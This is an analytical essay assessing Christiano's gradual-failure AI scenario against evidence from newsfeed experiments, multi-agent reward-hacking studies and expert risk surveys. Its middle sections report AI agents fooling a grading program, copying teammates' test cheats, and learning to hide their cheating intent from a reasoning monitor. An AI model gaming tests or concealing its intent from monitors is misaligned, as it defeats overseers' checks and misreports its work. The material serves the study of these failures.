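He thought A/B testing was much closer to steering. In the example above, a company might use an algorithm based only on today's clicks. If the company tested ordinary and extreme feeds for 100 days and kept the one with more clicks, it would choose the extreme feed, although neither the algorithm nor anyone at the company had planned to change people's views. Christiano noted that if companies ran such tests on more users and for longer, they really would steer the future towards whatever the tests measured. He agreed with Ngo that testing alone can't steer the very distant future, because nobody can wait that long for results.

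Ngo thought feeds were harmful but not a long-term threat. He expected AI-driven addiction to become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe. Many people avoid heroin because they know how addictive it is, and he expected similar knowledge about addictive software to spread, along with tools such as website blockers. He worried more about AI propaganda, which could provoke strong emotions and make a totalitarian takeover more likely.

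If Christiano is right about feeds, studies that find them harmless don't count against Part I, but studies that find them harmful are only weak evidence for it. Someone who cites polarization as the first stage of a gradual AI catastrophe can't also dismiss the null results by saying that feeds are too simple to matter.

### Experiments on feeds

Academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments together during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university.

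People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. These changes had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

Two related experiments gave similar results. In one, described in CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, researchers removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. Participants saw less political news and knew less about the news, but were not significantly more or less polarized. In the other, researchers showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and attitudes again stayed the same. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, concludes in a summary of this work that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarization.

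These experiments share a weakness because they mostly changed feeds that people were already using. If a feed influences people mainly when they first use it, switching it off later may do little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found evidence of this on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed.

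Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's political views more conservative. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. A combined index of political views showed a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it changed none of these views. Neither switch affected wellbeing, party loyalty or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

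Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. The researchers found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts they had followed.

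People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture, and the main effects come from only about 1,200 of them. The shift also seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences, so the conservative tilt may be better evidence about X than about algorithms that maximize clicks.

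Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether other algorithms would do better. They recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from trustworthy sources across the political spectrum.

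Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. That change is tiny for any one person, but it would reverse about two and a half years of increase at the average rate of recent decades. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing or on support for political violence.

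The extension worked only on desktop computers, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms made such changes themselves, because the people who write posts would adapt to the new rules.

### How much of Russell's claim the experiments test

Russell's claim combines several separate ones, and the experiments address only some of them.

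| Part of the claim | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Feeds favour posts that attract engagement | Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed |
| Feeds change people's views | Yes for some views on X; no detectable change on Facebook or Instagram |
| The changes make people more extreme | Little support: X's algorithm did not increase affective polarization, though other ranking methods reduced it slightly |
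| People become easier to predict | Not tested |
| The algorithm changes people because this brings more clicks | Not tested |

If the two untested parts of Russell's claim are true, feeds would be an early case of Part I. To test whether algorithmic feeds make people more predictable, a platform could give some users an algorithmic feed and others a chronological one for a year, then show everyone the same 200 posts. If Russell is right, a model should predict the algorithmic group's clicks more accurately. To test whether the algorithm benefits from changing people, the platform could check whether the algorithm gives up clicks early on and gets more later, as in the 100-day example.

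Social media is good evidence for the adoption step in one area of life, news. Gauthier and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of American adults called social media their main news source. It is weaker evidence for the gap step. Feeds are clearly good at attracting engagement, but the researchers who asked about wellbeing found that changing the feed made no difference. However, they measured reported wellbeing, and Christiano's essay distinguishes reported life satisfaction from actually living well.

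Guess said that evidence had been scarce largely because the platforms keep the relevant data to themselves. This concealment is ordinary corporate secrecy, and outsiders have partly got round it with browser extensions. The effect on X persists, which is a reason to act early, but people can still unfollow an account. Small harms that researchers can detect and reduce look much more like ordinary faults than a loss of control, although a slow failure might also begin with such harms.

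### AI agents that pass the test without doing the task

Christiano had in mind systems more capable than newsfeeds, and the AI agents of 2026 are closer to those systems. They can plan, write software and work in teams. They also sometimes reward hack, which means they find a way to score well on a measure without doing the task.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 100 agents at Google DeepMind that worked together on 71 open problems while a program graded their answers. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a way to fool the grading program, and the trick spread through a shared library and later through messages between agents. Within another 27 minutes, the program had accepted false solutions to the remaining 34. To anyone who looked only at the number of accepted solutions, the team would have seemed to almost double its speed.

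According to tbreak, a technology site, about 24% of the agents resisted. They audited the fake solutions, warned other agents, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but they could not enforce any of this. They resemble the watchdog systems in Christiano's 2021 story, except that people in the story can't tell which alarms are real. In this case the fraud was plain enough for the researchers to publish an account of it, and they could have let the resisting agents reject fake solutions.

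Vaid used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how such behaviour spreads. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each member's work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without a planted cheat, 33% of agents in these teams cheated in the opening round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

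Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater, but only 12 did when an honest agent had posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. When a cheat had already been accepted into the record, however, 82% still cheated after a warning.

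Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. In a smaller experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem. 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

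The 94% figure comes from problems that each contained a faulty test an agent could not pass honestly. In most of the experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often AI agents cheat at work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That doesn't mean Anthropic has solved the problem, and Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

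These results are better evidence for the gap step than anything available in 2019. The agents could write correct code and had clear instructions, but many still tried to pass the test instead of doing the task. Their behaviour was much more blatant than that of the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose sales pitches became only slightly less honest. Claude's behaviour shows that the gap isn't inevitable, at least on tasks like these.

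The experiments also support one part of the failed correction step, because catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. They provide no evidence that the failure would be permanent, since the agents had no control over the experiment and the cheating often stopped when the problem changed. A company that found such cheating could correct the faulty test and start again with new agents, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

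### Faults that come back hidden

A more worrying sign would be that repairs make the remaining faults harder to find. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that found something like this. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model that read this reasoning could detect reward hacking in programming tasks. The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimization, agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intent in their reasoning. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which penalizing only a model's final actions led to hidden cheating that carried over to new tasks.

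This is the best laboratory evidence so far for the concealment step, and it matches the mechanism in Christiano's 2021 story. But the researchers had another way to detect the agents' cheating, which the people in the story eventually lose.

A company could look for the same pattern in its own work by comparing its routine checks with careful audits that it never uses for training. Suppose that in 100 jobs the routine check finds 8 faults and the audit finds those 8 and 2 more. The company then trains its systems to avoid whatever the routine check detects. If the routine check now finds 1 fault and the audit finds 1 in total, the training has fixed the problem. If the routine check finds 1 and the audit finds 6 in total, there are fewer faults overall, but the routine check now misses 5 instead of 2.

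One bad result of this kind would still be an ordinary fault, because the audit found it. The evidence for Part I would be much stronger if the hidden share kept rising across many companies as their systems became more capable, and if better audits did not reduce it.

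## How the scenarios affected probability estimates and research priorities

The experiments on cheating agents came years after *What failure looks like*, so researchers who began to fear a gradual failure before those experiments had little evidence beyond the essay's argument. The fullest record of their views is a survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance, which Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett conducted in August 2020, seventeen months after Christiano published the essay. Clarke and Carlier both wrote about Part I of the essay that year.

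### The 2020 survey

Three researchers wrote to 135 people at organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. They published a short summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021.

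| Scenario | What it involves |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Part II of the 2019 essay | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Part I of the 2019 essay | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
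| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who then cause the catastrophe deliberately |
| Misuse | People cause a catastrophe with AI on purpose, outside such a war |

A sixth option, "other", covered all remaining scenarios. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

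The averages were similar, but individual respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less, and about half gave at least two scenarios 5% or less. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points.

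Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about a fair die). Some described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these scenarios had no public write-up.

The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%. 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and his co-authors warn that these people may have done so because they came to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, not because they found a sudden jump in AI capabilities less plausible.

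### Problems with the questions

The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-aligned AI would have prevented the war. The survey's authors had meant to include such cases, but agreed that their instructions should have made this clear. Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader complained that the definition combined harm from too much AI with harm from too little, which call for opposite remedies. The authors answered that they were asking what had gone wrong, and had left remedies to other surveys.

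They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped. This matters for Part I because respondents had to exclude any case in which Part II or the "Superintelligence" scenario also occurred. Someone who expects proxies to mislead society for ten years, and influence-seeking systems to then exploit the confusion and take over, would put the whole sequence under Part II, even if they found Part I entirely convincing as an account of how it began. A low share for Part I may therefore mean only that the respondent expected one of the other scenarios to follow.

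The label "Superintelligence" caused a smaller problem. Bostrom's book of that name contains many scenarios, and the authors later thought they should not have used its title for just one.

Some respondents may also have reported lower probabilities than they believed. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one researcher recalled taking a survey by a scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in August 2020, probably this one. The researcher felt uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, for fear of making the community look weird, but gave the honest figure anyway.

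Clarke, Carlier and Schuett said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, but they still thought the main findings held up. That seems fair for the finding that researchers disagreed, since no plausible misreading of the questions would by itself produce such a wide spread of answers. The exact share for Part I is much less reliable.

### From shares to probabilities

A 12% share for Part I means that if an AI catastrophe has happened, there is a 12% chance that Part I was the cause. This conditional probability is different from the overall chance that Part I will happen. For someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, Part I contributes 10% × 12% = 1.2 percentage points to that total. With the mean shares of 15% to 18%, it would contribute 1.5 to 1.8 points.

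An overall estimate of 10% is realistic for this group. Clarke and his co-authors left their respondents' overall estimates out of the public summary, but *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports them from the unpublished paper. The median was about 10%, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so the same 12% share would give Part I a probability anywhere from 0.012% to 12%.

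Multiplying the two medians doesn't show how likely the typical respondent thought Part I was. Suppose three people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%, and attribute 12%, 1% and 40% of that risk to Part I, respectively. The median risk is 10% and the median share is 12%, so their product is 1.2%. But the three people's probabilities for Part I are 0.12%, 0.1% and 20%, and the median of those is 0.12%, a tenth of that product.

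The survey also can't settle whether Christiano's essay made anyone more worried overall. Take two researchers who both read it in 2019:

- The first already put an AI catastrophe at 10%. After reading the essay, this researcher moves 1.2 points from other scenarios to Part I, and the total stays at 10%.
- The second had put an AI catastrophe at 8.8%. This researcher adds 1.2 points for Part I, and the total rises to 10%.

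Two respondents could both have reported a total risk of 10% and a share of 12% for Part I in August 2020, even if the essay had made only one of them think AI was more dangerous. Telling them apart would have required asking the same people for their totals before March 2019. The only question about changed views concerned the "Superintelligence" scenario, and a lower estimate for that scenario is compatible with a total that rose, fell or stayed the same.

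### Christiano's own numbers

Five months after he published the essay, Christiano estimated in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He said that he had made the number up and that it would be higher if AI arrived soon. The estimate covered only failures of intent alignment, so it excluded most of what people normally worry about with AI.

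Christiano had two reasons for thinking that alignment is a real problem. Developers may not be able to spot a system that is only pretending to behave well, which is close to the concern of Part II, and they can't select for good actions without a test for them, which is close to the concern of Part I. Together these reasons made him think that a serious problem was more likely than not, perhaps by two to one, but well below 90% likely.

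Christiano arrived at a much lower overall figure because he expected people to have several further chances to avoid disaster, which he called saving throws. They might cope with the problem just by trying, solve it on paper in advance, or decline to build systems that would destroy everything they value. He also thought that an unaligned AI would probably not be that bad, though this contributed little to his lower estimate. For illustration, four independent safeguards that each had a 40% chance of succeeding would all fail about 13% of the time. Christiano pointed out that real safeguards are not independent. An incompetent society is more likely to fail at all of them, but partial success at several could be enough to avoid disaster.

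The concern behind Part I was therefore part of his estimate, but it can't have come from the essay, which he wrote to explain a view he already held. When he spoke to Filan in 2021, his figure was 10% or 20%, and he thought a complete failure of alignment would mean losing nearly all of the future's value.

In 2023 Christiano published a longer list of estimates and for the first time separated several outcomes that people often lump together. The table shows how he estimated the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

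| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die for reasons other than a takeover | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its prospects in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The 10% that Christiano gave in 2019 is an expected loss of the future's value, so it can't be compared directly with the 22% and 46% he gave in 2023, which are probabilities. If a takeover destroyed half of the future's value, a 22% chance of one would mean an expected loss of 11%, almost the same as in 2019. If it destroyed 90%, the expected loss would be about 20%. Christiano also told readers that the numbers had half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% on one day and 66% on another.

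He gave no separate figure for Part I. A slow loss of control to misaligned systems would count as takeover, which he defined as AI governing the world without sharing people's values or caring much about helping them. The 15% includes people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. These are closer to the dangers Wei Dai had criticized the 2019 essay for omitting.

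One commenter started from quite different assumptions and estimated a 24% chance of a takeover, after setting aside a third of the probability for futures that fit none of the available categories. The commenter suspected that the two estimates were so close mainly because explicit numbers carry so little information in this field. If so, agreement among estimates is weak evidence that they measure the actual risk.

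### Carlsmith's revision

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In a note added to the paper in May 2022, he raised this estimate to above 10%, without introducing or dropping any scenarios.

Carlsmith later explained that the 5% bothered him because he realized he would be far more frightened than it implied if advanced AI arrived. He had also given a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if such AI is developed, which meant he would then be about 92% confident that things would turn out all right. With the 65% unchanged, a total risk above 10% requires a risk of at least 15% once the AI exists.

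Carlsmith's explanation also shows how a risk estimate can rise without anyone finding a better argument for danger. In his example, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If the boat then passes the place where a sign would have ruled out a waterfall, and there is no sign, the risk rises to 10%, although the person has learned nothing about how big waterfalls are. Similarly, someone who sees a 65% chance of advanced AI by 2070 and a 15% risk if it arrives has a total risk of just under 10%. Once they are sure it will arrive, the total is 15%. Much of the growth in concern since 2019 could have happened this way.

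Sceptics can also change their minds about the essay without changing their overall estimates of AI risk. Ngo came to view Part I more favourably in 2021, but if the danger it describes is only a form of the older worry about misaligned AI, anyone who had already accounted for that worry had no reason to raise their estimate. Hanson's doubts were partly about timing. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told interviewers in September 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

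### Newer surveys

Several groups have asked experts about AI risk since late 2025, but most of their questions either combine gradual loss of control with other outcomes or leave it out.

In the largest of these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the harm that each of 24 risks would do by 2030. Over three rounds, they could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For competition between AI developers or states, the figures were about 17% and 7%.

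These are high numbers for a five-year period, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or worldwide authoritarian lock-in, so the experts may have had very different outcomes in mind. Several of the 24 risks are elements of Part I, including people's overreliance on AI. Overreliance ranked only 20th for severity, but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. A gradual loss of influence could well be one of them, because it is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

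The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts this at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 1% and 2% if it is slow. A world in which people grow richer and lose control, as in Part I, would not count. The forecasters' reasons are still relevant because they reflect much the same disagreement as the one over failed correction. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, and some expected early disasters to prompt protective laws before anything so deadly happened.

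In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%. Combining the two outcomes hides differences in how respondents judged and defined them. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

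*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an end-of-year poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked about disempowerment and mass death separately. It asked how likely AI would be to disempower humanity without mass loss of life if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what humans can. The median answer was 15%, the same as for a catastrophe with mass deaths. But only about half a dozen people answered the disempowerment question, and it covered a sudden bloodless takeover as well as a gradual one. The poll is more useful as evidence that people define doom differently. About 80% of the 21 people who answered a separate question did not consider disempowerment to be doom. Someone who puts disempowerment at 60% and mass death at 15% could honestly report a "probability of doom" of either 15% or 75%, depending on whether they count disempowerment.

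Individual estimates for a gradual route can be much higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote one writer who gives a 40% chance that a process leading to human extinction will take place between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the following decade. The writer thinks it would most likely begin with the gradual automation of industries until they could sustain an economy without humans. This scenario is much closer to Critch's production web than to Part I, because it ends in human extinction.

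None of these figures can replace the share for Part I in the 2020 survey or show whether that share has grown. A better survey question would cover a permanent loss of most human influence without mass deaths, with a separate question about whether the loss was sudden or gradual. Respondents would also need to say how well people live in the scenario they have in mind, since some would not consider a comfortable version a catastrophe.

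### What researchers chose to work on

Many works on AI risk cite the 2019 essay, but a citation doesn't show that the essay changed anyone's plans. The first footnote of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists it with seven other sources for the worry that AI could destroy humanity's potential, and Carlsmith would presumably have had that worry without the essay.

He gave a more telling reason for part of that report's content in a 2021 discussion of takeover scenarios. He said he wanted to answer people who thought everything would be fine as long as no single system suddenly became all-powerful, so he looked closely at decisions to deploy AI, small accidents that might serve as warnings, and how society corrects its mistakes. Gradual scenarios in general therefore helped shape his questions, though he did not single out Part I.

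The scenarios' clearest influence is on the study of scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that researchers should examine the less familiar ones in more detail, because survey respondents gave all five scenarios similar probabilities while "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the rest. They mentioned the warm reception of Critch's and Christiano's 2021 stories as another reason to think such work was worthwhile. In September 2021, Clarke helped compare seven prominent takeover scenarios, five of which came from Christiano or Critch. Two of the survey's five options came from the 2019 essay, so the essay also affected how researchers described their own fears. A respondent limited to those options might give 12% to Part I without having thought of it as a separate danger before.

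The essay's effect on technical research is harder to show. Part I gives an obvious reason to work on supervising AI at tasks whose results people can't easily measure. But when Christiano wrote the essay, he was already developing a method for this, iterated amplification, in which a person judges difficult work with the help of AI systems that handle smaller pieces of it. The essay may still have helped others see why such work mattered.

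By 2025 the general idea had reached documents with a much wider readership. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control to include both people "passively ceding control" and AI systems actively undermining it. It recommends trying to quantify how likely the most promising methods of control are to succeed. Gradual loss of control therefore has a place on a prominent research agenda, though this doesn't show that Christiano's 2019 essay put it there. Later writers do not always trace the idea back that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes them as a recent class and takes its two main examples from 2025. One of these, the paper on gradual disempowerment, quotes Christiano's essay as one of several earlier works.

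Other developments would have pushed researchers in the same direction without Christiano's essay. By 2019 deep learning had become the most successful approach to AI, and anyone who trained systems to score well had reason to think about what happens when the score measures the wrong thing. Some researchers had also stopped expecting a sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence. For anyone who expected many companies to deploy gradually improving systems, a scenario about such systems was the natural one to write. Christiano held both of these views, so his essay was as much a result of the shift as a cause of it.

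The respondents' fields also seem to have mattered. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people who worked on policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical jobs gave somewhat more to the failure to solve hard optimization problems. The difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. Their work may have drawn their attention to certain dangers, or they may have chosen it because those dangers already worried them. Either explanation could account for differences as large as any that an essay is likely to have caused.

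The February 2026 summit also showed how hard it is to tell whether a piece of writing changed people's priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents as a group leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI to arrive later. One critic pointed out that the organizers had invited people with similar views and circulated memos by prominent figures that promoted work on preventing human power grabs. An organizer answered that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos, and had been thinking about the question for much longer. An essay's effect on a whole field over seven years is even harder to isolate than the memos' effect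 on a few dozen people within weeks.

### Whether the work began too early

Hanson thought that even a correct argument for danger would not justify much work in 2019. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he wrote that people should not try to solve AI's agency problems so long before they know the details, even if those problems turn out to be unusually severe. He told AI Impacts that money and talent used on AI risk now are unavailable for anything else, and that researchers will understand the problem better later. He expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In his experience, people who usefully anticipate problems generally work from actual designs, not abstract descriptions of future systems. He also thought that AI was too far off to justify building up a field of specialists.

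A commenter on Hanson's post asked him which existing projects he would cut. Hanson replied that he had sampled the work without reviewing it all, and had seen nothing that seemed worth doing now instead of later. But he added that somebody should always be trying a little, because otherwise nobody could judge whether the time had come. He was therefore objecting to the scale of the effort. Another commenter asked whether any other field had ever started too early and, if not, why researchers and funders should be so impatient about this one.

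Christiano's case for starting research early rested on how few people were doing it. He told AI Impacts that if researchers understood the problem really well in advance, they might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. He guessed that one additional person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or one chance in 20,000 of saving the future, which he considered worthwhile. He also thought clearer arguments would make it easier to persuade people not to build dangerous systems, so early research could help even without a technical solution.

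Suppose a year of research now yields one unit of progress, while a year of research in two decades yields ten, because researchers can then study real systems. In 2021 Christiano gave a 25% chance that within 20 years AI would be roughly doubling what people get done. If research after that point came too late to help, waiting would yield 7.5 units on average. That is still far more than one, so short timelines alone do not defeat Hanson's argument for waiting. But if the later field is so crowded that each extra researcher achieves only a tenth as much, the 7.5 units become 0.75, and the early year is worth more. Whether waiting is better depends heavily on how much the later researchers will need the early ones, which neither man tried to measure.

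Specialists also take time to train. Christiano told Filan that perhaps three years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. A student who began a doctorate when the first arrived might not finish before the second. If Hanson's concrete signs of trouble appear only around then, a society that waited for them would have money but few trained specialists.

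Hanson's timescale now looks much too long, since half of the respondents at the 2026 summit gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. His argument about the value of concrete designs was stronger. The best evidence on whether AI systems pursue the measure instead of the task comes from experiments that nobody could have run in 2019, because the agents did not exist. That supports his view that much of the useful research had to wait. It is a weaker objection to the scenarios, which took a few people little time to write and showed later researchers what to look for.
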